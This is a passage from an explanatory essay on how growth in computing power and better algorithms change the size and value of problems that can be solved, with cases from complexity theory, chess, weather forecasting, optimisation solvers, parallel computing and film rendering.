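But not every hard problem has a good approximation. Suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible so that every corridor has a guard on at least one end. A simple method is to pick a corridor with no guard, post guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. Even the best plan needs a guard at one end of each corridor picked, so the method never uses more than twice the minimum. Earlier work had shown that this guarantee is essentially the best possible if the unique games conjecture is true, and OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. Guaranteeing a fixed improvement, say 1.9 times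 the minimum, is therefore as hard as solving an NP-hard problem exactly. Like the other results of complexity theory, this one applies to guarantees for all inputs, so a particular museum might still get a nearly perfect plan.

### Constant factors

The number a can matter a great deal in practice, even though it does not affect the growth rate. Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can make a computation several orders of magnitude faster. Two agents could face the same cost function and still differ greatly in the size of problem they can solve.

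This is a good reply to step 3 when running time is polynomial. If an n³ program becomes a hundred times faster, it can handle problems 4.6 times as large in the same time. But if running time grows as 2^n, the same improvement adds only six or seven items. Gwern suggests that better implementation might let an agent double its input or multiply it by ten. At 2^n, going from 50 items to 100 would take 2⁵⁰ times as much computing, about a million billion times, and a programmer could not make up that difference without a different method.

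A large constant factor can also make a method with a better exponent useless. Multiplying two tables of numbers is one of the most common operations in scientific computing and AI. For tables with n rows and n columns, the textbook method takes about n³ steps. OpenAI's October release reduced the exponent to about 2.25. If nothing else changed, a thousandfold rise in computing power would then allow tables 21.5 times as wide, instead of 10 times as wide. But earlier record-holding methods had constant factors so large that nobody used them, and a better exponent alone doesn't solve this.

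### From size to value

Even if the size of the problems we can solve grows slowly, the value of solving them can grow quickly. Suppose a problem with n items takes 2^n steps to solve, and each extra item makes the solution 50% more valuable. A thousandfold rise in computing power adds only ten items, but multiplies the value by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Value then grows as a power law of computing power, with an exponent of about 0.58. The odds of winning at chess follow nearly the same rule.

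If the computation needed to solve a problem of size n grows as n^k, and the value of solving it grows as n^m, then value grows as computing power to the power m/k. Returns diminish if m is less than k, but complexity theory provides only k.

Most of Gwern's examples of small advantages with large effects come from competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. An investor who earns an extra 1% a year can eventually become a billionaire. A shipping company whose profit is a few percent of revenue would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its routes. Small advantages can also accumulate over repeated contests. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo, as of 2016, would win about 94% of single games against human champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but 99.8% of five-game matches.

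These examples are persuasive evidence against step 4 as a general rule, but weaker evidence that faster computers bring large benefits to everyone. The shipping company gains an advantage because its rivals still use their old routes. If all the companies buy the same software, their costs fall by 1–2% and none has an advantage. The value of more computing power can also level off, as it does for the firm with only seven deliveries a day.

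### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Typical cases, approximations and faster chips do not reduce the number of operations needed for an exact answer in the worst case. Most experts believed that for 3-SAT this number grows exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) operations in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If ETH is true, exponential growth in computing power can produce only linear growth in the number of variables that an algorithm can handle in the worst case.

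OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The company announced the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Both companies' algorithms can also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. Both companies had their results formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

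The o(n) in Anthropic's title stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. One example is √n, which is 10% of n when n is 100 but 0.1% when n is a million. If the work grows as 2^(cn), each extra variable multiplies it by the same factor, whereas if it grows as 2^o(n), the average factor per variable approaches 1 as n grows.

The table shows how much this could matter by comparing a hypothetical problem that takes 2^√n operations with one that takes 2^n, as computing power rises by a factor of 1,024 at a time.

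| Operations available | Solvable size at cost 2^n | Solvable size at cost 2^√n |
|---|---|---|
| about a thousand | 10 | 100 |
| about a million | 20 | 400 |
| about a billion | 30 | 900 |
| about a trillion | 40 | 1,600 |

The first thousandfold rise in computing power takes the largest solvable n from 100 to 400, instead of adding 10, and each further rise adds more variables than the last. Solvable size grows with the square of time. This is still slower than the exponential growth under any polynomial cost, but someone counting variables would see progress speed up instead of staying steady.

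The real algorithm is far from this good. OpenAI's running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and conditions. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor, here in the exponent. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave a rough version, e^(n/√log n), which makes it easier to see how slowly the savings arrive. If we take that literally, with natural logarithms, the cost at a million variables is about 1.31^n, no better than the 1.307^n record that it was supposed to beat. Reducing it to 1.1^n would take nearly 10⁴⁸ variables.

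The algorithm's constants are also very large. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculates from OpenAI's paper that the version with the stated running time tries every combination unless the number of variables or conditions reaches 2^131,071, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a problem that large. The older methods are therefore much faster on every problem that fits in a computer, and the new algorithm has no practical use as it stands.

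Gwern listed ways around a hard problem and ranked the possibility that experts are wrong about complexity as the least important in practice. That ranking has held up so far for 3-SAT.

### What the refutation leaves open

The refutation doesn't extend to every hard problem. Fortnow points out that exact route planning still takes about 2^n steps. Subset sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list to reach an exact total, still takes about 2^(n/2). Either problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables. A simple translation of a route with n stops uses one variable for each combination of a stop and a position on the route, or n² variables in total. Fifty stops become 2,500 variables, and even with a modest saving, solving 3-SAT with that many variables takes far more than 2⁵⁰ steps.

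If translating a problem of size n into 3-SAT produces n² variables, a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(N^0.4) steps for N variables would solve the original problem in 2^(n^0.8) steps, which is faster than trying every possibility. But with n³ variables it would take 2^(n^1.2) steps, which is slower. Translations of some NP problems produce even higher powers of n, so a fast method for all of them would need the exponent of N to shrink towards zero. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's algorithm doesn't come close to this.

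The refutation also removed the support for many other results without disproving them. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk studied edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, which takes about n² steps to compute. They proved that no substantially faster method exists unless a stronger version of ETH is false. Refuting ETH also refuted the stronger version, so as far as anyone knows a faster method could exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one.

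Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses how the evidence changed for three conjectures about minimum running times: ETH, one about 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero), and one about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted a list of reasons to believe the conjectures, and one reason for each was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. All three have now been disproved. Anthropic reduced the running time for 3SUM from n² to n^1.9992 and for shortest paths from n³ to n^2.9995.

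These improvements are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the work even with no extra overhead. But they weaken the argument that the work a problem takes must be near its minimum because nobody has reduced it. Gasarch suggests replacement conjectures that leave more room for faster algorithms, such as a minimum of about n^1.5 for 3SUM. For 3-SAT, he proposes that there is some c between 0 and 1 for which no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(n^c) time. If the limit were around c = ½, 3-SAT would resemble the made-up example.

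P versus NP, the most famous question about how computing time grows with problem size, is still open. The question is whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, contains every problem in NP. If it does, 3-SAT and exact route planning both have polynomial-time methods, and the sizes that computers can solve could grow exponentially. Most computer scientists believe that P doesn't contain all of NP. In June 2026 Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that nobody had even a viable approach to settling the question, and that current methods were too weak to prove that SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, can't be solved in n² time. He thought OpenAI's October results brought an answer no closer.

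A proof that P equals NP wouldn't necessarily make these problems easy. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but a thousandfold rise in computing power would increase the size of problem it can solve by only 7%. For problems with between 2 and nearly 1,000 items, it would take more steps than an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ.

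## What more computing and better algorithms have bought in chess, weather and optimisation

A cost function doesn't tell us how much better a chess program or a weather forecast becomes when its computer gets faster. For that we need historical records, which Thompson and colleagues collected for five fields. In each field they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

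Here b is the gain that went with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 | 95% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 | 51% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 | 145% |
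| BP's offshore exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 | 70% |

Computing power explained 73% to 92% of the variation for temperature forecasts four to seven days ahead, where 100% would mean that every data point lay exactly on the line. The growth rates come from fitted trends, so they differ slightly from rates calculated from the first and last years, such as NOAA's 48%.

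The chess records run from 1957 to 2019. Computing power that grows 38% a year increases tenfold about every seven years. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that comes to 34 points a year, and programs actually gained 37.6. IBM's engineers used a similar rule when they planned Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. Because they made this forecast in advance and relied on it to build the machine, it is better evidence than a trend line fitted afterwards.

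The Go results are much more scattered. In 2006, the best programs began to evaluate moves by sampling many possible continuations. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol ten years later, it used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had.

In weather forecasting, NOAA's computing power grew by nearly eight factors of ten between 1972 and 2017. Each factor of ten cut the error in three-day forecasts by a third of a degree, which accounts for about 2.5 of the 2.8 degrees by which the error fell. Much of the extra computing went into finer grids. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) shrank its grid cells from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Forecasters would like to reach 1 kilometre, with more detail in each cell, but this would require about 2,000 times as much computing power. At NOAA's rate of growth, that would take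 another nineteen years.

The growth in computing power came from higher spending as well as cheaper chips. The cost of the machines used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and fell after Deep Blue won. So some of the steady progress before 1997 came from rising budgets.

### Computing power against dry wells

Oil is the only one of the five fields in which the researchers tried to measure growing difficulty separately from growing computing power. Exploration companies send sound waves into the rock and calculate its structure from the echoes. BP's need for about 2.1 times as much computing power each year follows from two figures, the 43-point gain per tenfold increase and the 14-point yearly loss as easy sites ran out. The yearly change in its success rate, in percentage points, is

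change = 43 × log₁₀(growth factor of computing power) − 14

For the success rate to hold steady, the two terms have to cancel:

growth factor = 10^(14/43) ≈ 2.1

To keep its success rate level, BP therefore needed to double its computing power about every eleven months. At the Moore's law pace of 60% a year, extra computing would add about 9 points a year, and the success rate would still fall by 5. BP's growth of 70% a year adds about 10 points, so the success rate falls by 4. If the price of computing fell at the Moore's law rate, BP could have done this by raising its computing budget by about a third every year.

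These numbers can't be right for the whole period, though. A loss of 4 points a year from 1999 to 2020 adds up to more than 80 points, which is only possible if nearly every well succeeded at the start. Thompson and colleagues give no margin of error for the 14-point decline. The 43-point benefit is also doubtful, since their analysis of short-term changes put it at 22. With a benefit of 22 and the same decline, BP would have needed 4.3 times as much computing power each year, but a smaller benefit would probably come with a smaller decline.

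I would trust the direction of the result more than the figure of 2.1. Depletion seems to have offset much, perhaps all, of what BP gained from computing. The computers could still have been a good purchase. An offshore well costs $650 million on average, by one estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite, so avoiding a single dry one would pay for a lot of computing.

### How much credit the computers deserve

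Chess ratings and computing power both rose for sixty years, but any two quantities that rise steadily will fit a straight line well when plotted against each other, even if they are unrelated. Thompson and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compares the change in performance from one data point to the next with the change in computing power.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase, from levels | From changes |
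|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 93 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 209 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.21°F |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points | 7.5 |
| BP's offshore exploration | 43 percentage points | 22 |

In a test that compares changes in computing power with changes in performance, the link between the two remains strong for Go. The protein result adds little because it rests on only four changes. In chess, changes in computing power explained only 3% of the changes in rating, and for weather forecasts four to seven days ahead the test found no reliable effect. The test is harsh because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine, and it treats a delayed gain as evidence that computing power didn't help.

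Thompson and colleagues' main evidence that computing power causes better results comes from experiments in the fields themselves. Before NOAA buys a computer twice as fast, for example, it can run a forecast for twice as long on the old one and see whether the result improves. They also point out that organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which would be odd if the machines didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that computing power improves results, but not that a tenfold increase improves forecasts by a third of a degree.

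Chess allows a cleaner experiment, in which a program plays against a copy of itself that is allowed to examine twice as many positions. For the program Houdini 3, doubling the number of positions added 303 Elo points when the search was very small and 79 when it was about a thousand times as large. A single program therefore gains less from each doubling as its computer gets faster. Yet the historical line stayed straight from 1957 to 2019, at about 73 points per doubling, probably because programmers kept writing new programs that made better use of the new machines.

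Gains from more computing power are hard to separate from gains from better algorithms. In the late 1970s geophysicists knew how to model rock in three dimensions but lacked the computing power, so they worked with two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional modelling became practical by 1982. In one set of figures, 70% of wells succeeded with it and 30–35% without it. If a line is fitted to computing power, the whole improvement is counted as a gain from computers, and Thompson and colleagues accept that their estimates include the effect of the algorithms needed to use the extra power.

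Other methods attribute more of the progress to algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in Go and, from noisy data, about half in chess. This doesn't contradict the 88% for chess, because when hardware and algorithms improve together, either one can statistically account for most of the variation by itself.

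The choice of scale also matters. Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in computing power brought linear gains, but the power laws they fitted to the same data did about as well. For three-day forecasts, the power law explained 92% of the variation and the straight line 94%. For Go, the figures were 63% and 49%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the power-law fits predict the logarithm of performance. Neither form can be right everywhere. A power law for Elo ratings means little because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and a straight line for forecast error falls below zero, which is impossible, after about nine more tenfold increases in computing power.

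In practice, a logarithm and a weak power law hardly differ here, because the power-law exponents are so small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With the exponent for three-day forecasts, about 0.035, halving the error requires 28 doublings of computing power, which would take NOAA about fifty years. The records therefore support slow and fairly steady gains from exponential growth in computing power, but they are too rough to settle which of the two rules underlies those gains.

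### New programs on old computers

Running a new program on an old machine is one way to isolate the contribution of algorithms. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post by Hippke, approximated this for chess by reducing the number of positions a modern program, Stockfish 8, could examine until it fell to Kasparov's level. Playing at that level required a computer that could carry out 68 million instructions a second, and a 486 desktop processor from 1994 managed 70 million. With modern software, an ordinary home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips beat him.

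Hippke estimates that better algorithms gained as much as two to three orders of magnitude more computing power would, or about ten years of hardware progress. However, the old machine was simulated, and Stockfish still had a modern machine's memory. The advantage also shrank on even slower machines, where no program can compute much.

Testing a modern program on an old computer can understate progress in software, because the program was designed for modern machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* therefore proposes also testing the old program on modern hardware. In its hypothetical example, the new program beats the old one using 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete. Better algorithms would then provide a gain of a factor of 100 on the old machine and 10,000 on the new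 one, and neither number would be the single correct measure of algorithmic progress.

Over the two decades to 2019, better algorithms contributed about as much as better machines to progress on the logic problem SAT. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested this by reviving twenty-year-old hardware and software. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as the old solvers did on 2019 computers.

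### Eighty-two years to one minute

The most famous speed-up comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when costs and limits are all simple sums. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by a council of science advisers to the US president, gives an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 could be solved in about one minute in 2003, about 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

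*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes what looks like the original test behind the 82-year figure. Bixby solved a production-planning problem with about 1.6 million variables using successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial program, all on the same type of processor. The 1988 version took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of 43,500 times. Multiplying 29.8 days by the hardware factor of 1,000 gives almost exactly 82 years. So the algorithmic factor appears to come from a real measurement, while the hardware factor looks like a round estimate.

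The factor of 43,000 still comes from only one problem. In their own survey, Bixby and colleagues credited algorithms and machines with a factor of about 1,000 each in linear programming over roughly the same years, according to *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). The 43,000 is therefore unusually large.

Measured speed-ups also depend heavily on how they are calculated. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. Bixby reports that CPLEX became 29,530 times faster at such problems between 1991 and 2007. Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions on a nearly identical set of problems and found a speed-up of only 68 times. Bixby had multiplied the gains from each successive version, while Lodi compared the first version with the last directly. The 1991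 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit of 30,000 seconds, against 67% for the 2007 version. When a program runs out of time, the full time it needed is unknown, and the measured speed-up comes out too low.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of Gurobi, which sells these programs, designed a well-known 21-year benchmark and analysed the results. He had an incentive to find a lot of progress, although the time limit again lowered the estimate.

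In the most careful comparison, Koch and colleagues compared the best result from several programs of about 2001 with the best from several of about 2020, and separated the effects of software and hardware.

| Speed-up, about 2001 to 2020 | Linear programming | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Algorithms | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| Total | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |

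Hardware became 20 times faster in two decades, doubling in speed only every four and a half years, far slower than Moore's law. Much of the growth in computing power came from extra processors working in parallel, which speed up old programs very little automatically. Algorithms for mixed-integer problems improved by about 22% a year.

Speed-ups on individual problems varied widely around the averages. These programs split a problem into branches and discard any branch that can't contain the best answer. On one test problem, the old software on an old computer explored 687,056 branches in 411 seconds, while the new software on a new computer explored 915 in 0.03 seconds, a 13,700-fold speed-up. On another problem, the total speed-up was only 57-fold.

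The factor of 50 also leaves out every problem that the old programs couldn't solve at all. Of 240 standard test problems, there were 149 that none of the old programs could solve, even with a modern computer and 24 hours. The new programs typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues declined to turn this into a speed-up because they could get anything from 37 to 8,125 out of the same runs by varying the time limit and the penalty for failure.

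Twelve times as much computing helped the old programs little. When they ran for up to 24 hours instead of two, they solved only 14 more of the 339 mixed-integer problems, about 4% of the collection. On that evidence, a 2001 program would have improved very slowly as computers got faster, and the large gains came from changing the program.

Work on algorithms may also be bringing diminishing returns. Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems, though in 2022 they still saw significant improvements with every solver release. Programmers have since begun to use graphics chips to solve linear programs, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). None of the leading solvers used them in 2020.

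### How typical these speed-ups are

People write about solvers and chess partly because progress there has been so good. Sherry and Thompson (2021) sought a fairer sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*. They searched 57 textbooks for important problems and found 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods for one problem. They then traced the families' improvements through more than 1,100 papers.

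Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because somebody had replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one, a gain that no foreseeable growth in hardware could match. In 1971, for example, Donald Knuth cut the time needed to build the best possible search tree from exponential to n³, and two other researchers reduced it to n log n in the same year.

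The results depend on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly with input size saves more work on larger inputs. Going from n² steps to n log n reduces the work by a factor of about 100 when n is 1,000 and more than 30 million when n is a billion. The median algorithm family improved more than hardware did only on problems with more than about a trillion items.

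An algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly with problem size can have a larger constant factor, as happened in matrix multiplication. Sherry and Thompson counted individual steps for the 65% of algorithm families where they could, and found that constant factors had generally not grown, so matrix multiplication seems to be an exception.

Improvements to any one algorithm family are also rare. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so a user might see no progress for decades and then a huge improvement. The rate peaked in the 1970s, when 34% of the families known at the time improved, and fell afterwards. Some algorithms had reached their mathematical limit, and for others the easy ideas may have run out. The data end in 2019, before AI systems began to find new algorithms in large numbers.

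Sherry and Thompson's survey counted only better worst-case guarantees for exact answers. That leaves out most of the improvement in optimisation, where Koch and colleagues saw little theoretical progress in linear programming but measured a ninefold speed-up. The survey is therefore a fair guide to textbook algorithms, but it probably understates what users gained from practical tricks. The gains from those tricks also accumulate more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden jump in the ratings of the best chess programs as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years' progress and came partly from new hardware.

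Much of today's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold. This fits the claim that exponential growth in computing brings steady gains, but Grace couldn't tell how much of the growth in the record came from hardware. Progress later slowed to less than two digits a year for numbers with no special structure, with the record rising from 232 digits at the end of 2009 to 250 in early 2020.

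In the six areas Grace studied, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Such similar rates would be a strange coincidence if the two kinds of progress were unrelated. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore without a fast computer. The rate of hardware progress would then determine how fast algorithms improve. This seems plausible for chess programs and solvers, which people improve by running them many thousands of times. It fits textbook algorithms less well, since their progress slowed after the 1970s while hardware kept improving rapidly.

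If the explanation is even partly right, the gains from algorithms aren't independent of the gains from hardware and can't simply be added to them, and slower progress in chips would also slow progress in algorithms.

### When a new method leaves the old curve

For decades, programs that predicted the shape of a protein searched through possible shapes for a good one. Volunteers lent their home computers to one such project, Rosetta@home, whose researchers tested what more searching would achieve. Ten times as much computing raised their scores by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, going by the regression that Thompson and colleagues report. (Their text gives 3% to 8%, which appears to be a slip.)

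AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in the 2020 prediction contest, was a neural network that had learned from the roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined. Between 2015 and AlphaFold 2, the scores in Thompson and colleagues' data rose from 65 to 92, and computing use rose about 29,000-fold. At Rosetta@home's rate, that much extra computing would have added fewer than four points.

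The figure of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing therefore mostly reflects changes in method. AlphaFold 2 lies close to the fitted line, but it largely determined that line, because the line was fitted to five points and AlphaFold 2 used the most computing. Only five of about 200 papers from the contests gave enough information to estimate their computing power. Running the trained AlphaFold 2 also took little enough computing for DeepMind to publish predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins by 2022.

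Weather forecasting changed in a similar way a few years later. A conventional model calculates the physics of every cell in its grid. A machine-learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere directly, typically six hours ahead, and uses each prediction to make the next one. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. It was more accurate than ECMWF's leading physics-based model on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

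National and international forecasters soon adopted the approach. ECMWF put its own machine-learned model into operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the new model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional global model. NOAA found that the new model predicted the paths of tropical storms better at longer range but their strength less well.

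Using 0.3% of the computing power is a reduction by a factor of about 330. NOAA's computing power took about fifteen years to grow by that factor. A forecaster who looked only at the old relationship between computing and accuracy could not have predicted this reduction.

The saving is smaller than it looks because it leaves out the computing used for training. The networks also depend on physics-based models. They are trained largely on reconstructions of past weather, which scientists make by combining observations with such a model, and each new forecast starts from a description of the current atmosphere made in much the same way. The first operational versions also used coarser grids, with cells about 30 kilometres wide at ECMWF, compared with 9 for its physics-based model.

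A method that needs less computing doesn't necessarily make the next improvement easier. In NOAA's records, each extra day of forecast at the same accuracy took very roughly thirty times as much computing power. If that ratio still held, a 330-fold saving in computing would add less than two days. NOAA reported a gain of 18 to 24 hours from the machine-learned version of its ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The old ratio may not apply to neural networks, whose accuracy depends on training data as well as computing. But in either kind of model, small errors in the starting conditions still grow as the forecast runs forward.

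## Why users of faster computers take on larger problems

A weather forecast for tomorrow has to be ready today, however fast the computer is. A weather service that buys a faster machine usually refines its grid, so its forecasters wait about as long as before. They could run the old grid in a fraction of the time, but they would rather have a better forecast. Users who take on larger problems may therefore notice no increase in speed, even when the computation needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

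### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Computer designers argued about this when they were deciding whether to build machines with many processors. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors do nothing for those parts. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on a single processor. A share s of that time is serial, and N processors can divide the rest among themselves. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N, so

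speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With 1,000 processors and 1% serial work, the speed-up is only about 91. Even with unlimited processors it could never pass 100.

John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, replied that this formula assumes people run the same problem on every machine. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote that hardly anyone does so outside academic research. People with a more powerful computer make the grid finer or add time steps until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The serial parts, such as loading the program, stay about the same length while the parallel part grows. If a job takes one unit of time on N processors, and a share s′ of that time is serial, a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N. So

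scaled speed-up = s′ + (1 − s′)N

With 1,000 processors and 1% serial work, that comes to about 990.

The two 1% figures describe different jobs. Amdahl's is the serial share of the time on one processor, and Gustafson's, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains, is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. Suppose a job runs for 100 seconds on 1,000 processors, and one second of it is serial. All the processors are busy for the other 99 seconds, so a single processor would need 99,001 seconds. By Amdahl's measure, the serial share is only about 0.001%, and his formula then also gives a speed-up of 990. Conversely, a job that is 1% serial on one processor is 91% serial on 1,000, because the parallel part takes much less time.

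The two laws therefore never contradict each other, although newspapers in 1988 suggested that Gustafson's team had disproved Amdahl's law. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) objected to that coverage.

### The experiments at Sandia

Gustafson, Montry and Benner ran three simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors (*Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, 1988). They first kept the size of each problem fixed as they used more processors, then let it grow with the number of processors.

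| Simulation | Speed-up, same problem | Speed-up, larger problem |
|---|---|---|
| Surface waves | 637 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Bending of a beam | 502 | 1,019 |

The beam program divides a beam into small pieces called elements. With 2,048 elements, the program took 4.5 hours on one processor and 32 seconds on 1,024 processors. Each of the 1,024 had only two elements to work on, and communication took a third of the time. For the larger problem, every processor got 2,048 elements, about two million in total. A hundred rounds of calculation took 1,502 seconds, compared with 1,500 seconds for a single processor working on 2,048 elements.

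A single processor had far too little memory to run the two-million-element beam problem, so the time it would have taken, about 20 years, is an estimate by Gustafson and colleagues.

Even the speed-ups for unchanged problems were far above what many engineers expected. In 1985 Alan Karp had offered a prize for a 200-fold speed-up on a real scientific program, and all three simulations exceeded that without any increase in problem size. The serial part of these programs was 0.1% or less, while engineers commonly assumed several percent for a scientific program.

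The larger-problem test kept the number of elements per processor constant, but not the running time. A finer beam needs more rounds of calculation, roughly in proportion to the number of elements along each side, so the total work grows as about n^1.5, where n is the number of elements. The full two-million-element job would have needed more than a week, compared with 4.5 hours for the small one, and the team didn't run it to the end. An engineer who wanted an answer in 4.5 hours could have used about 100 times as many elements as the small job, which is still a large gain but much less than 1,019, and the grid would have been ten times as fine in each direction.

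### Film frames that still take hours

Gustafson's account of what users do came from experience at Sandia, not from a survey. Animated film provides another example. Rendering is the computation that turns a description of a scene into a picture, and in the 1980s the graphics researcher Jim Blinn proposed the law that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." *A Brief History of Physically Based Rendering* explains that a feature film can need more than a hundred thousand images by a fixed date, which limits the time available for each one, and film-makers fill that time with as much detail as they can.

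At Pixar, rendering time per frame increased. According to figures quoted in *Rendering Frames at Pixar*, an average frame took two hours for *Toy Story* on 1995 hardware and 15 hours for *Cars* on 2005 hardware, despite a 300-fold rise in computing power. If the 300-fold rise refers to the speed of each machine, a *Cars* frame needed 2,250 times as much computation. Pixar could let each frame run longer because it had more computers. It later went from about 3,000 processors for *Cars* to about 20,000 for *Monsters University*, Vanian (2015) reported.

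Studios used some of the extra computing power to give characters more hair. The furry monster Sulley had 1.1 million hairs in 2001 and 5.5 million in 2013. Studios also began to simulate how light bounces around a scene. A researcher had published a general method for this in 1986, but a small picture of two spheres took seven hours to render on a computer that cost about $280,000. When such methods became practical for studios, the results looked better and the artists got more done, because they no longer had to adjust every shadow by hand.

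Artists sometimes benefit more from a shorter wait than from a better picture. *The Workflow Scale*, an essay on computer animation, argues that modest speed-ups don't shorten the wait, because artists make their scenes more complicated. The speed-ups that matter most are large enough to change how an artist works, as when a job that used to run overnight finishes while the artist is still looking at the screen.

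### Why the wait can settle at one length

A deadline explains a constant wait easily enough, but people without deadlines may behave in the same way. Suppose each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the value of a result, as it roughly did for chess ratings and forecast errors. Suppose also that each hour of waiting costs the user w. With a computer of speed C running for t hours,

net benefit = a × ln(C × t) − w × t

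where a measures how much the user values extra computation. After t hours, a little more running time adds value at a rate of a/t per hour and costs w per hour. The user should stop when the two are equal, at t = a/w.

The best run time doesn't depend on the computer's speed. If a is $300 and an hour's wait costs $100, the best run lasts three hours on any machine. On a computer a thousand times as fast, the user still waits three hours but gets a result worth about $2,070 more. The wait stays the same even if a problem twice as large needs only twice as much computation, so a constant wait isn't evidence that problems are getting disproportionately harder.

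The best wait depends on how we assume value grows with computation. If value follows a power law, the best wait gets longer as computers improve, which would fit the Pixar example. If value levels off, as it does for the firm with only seven deliveries a day, the best wait shrinks towards zero.

### Rebound

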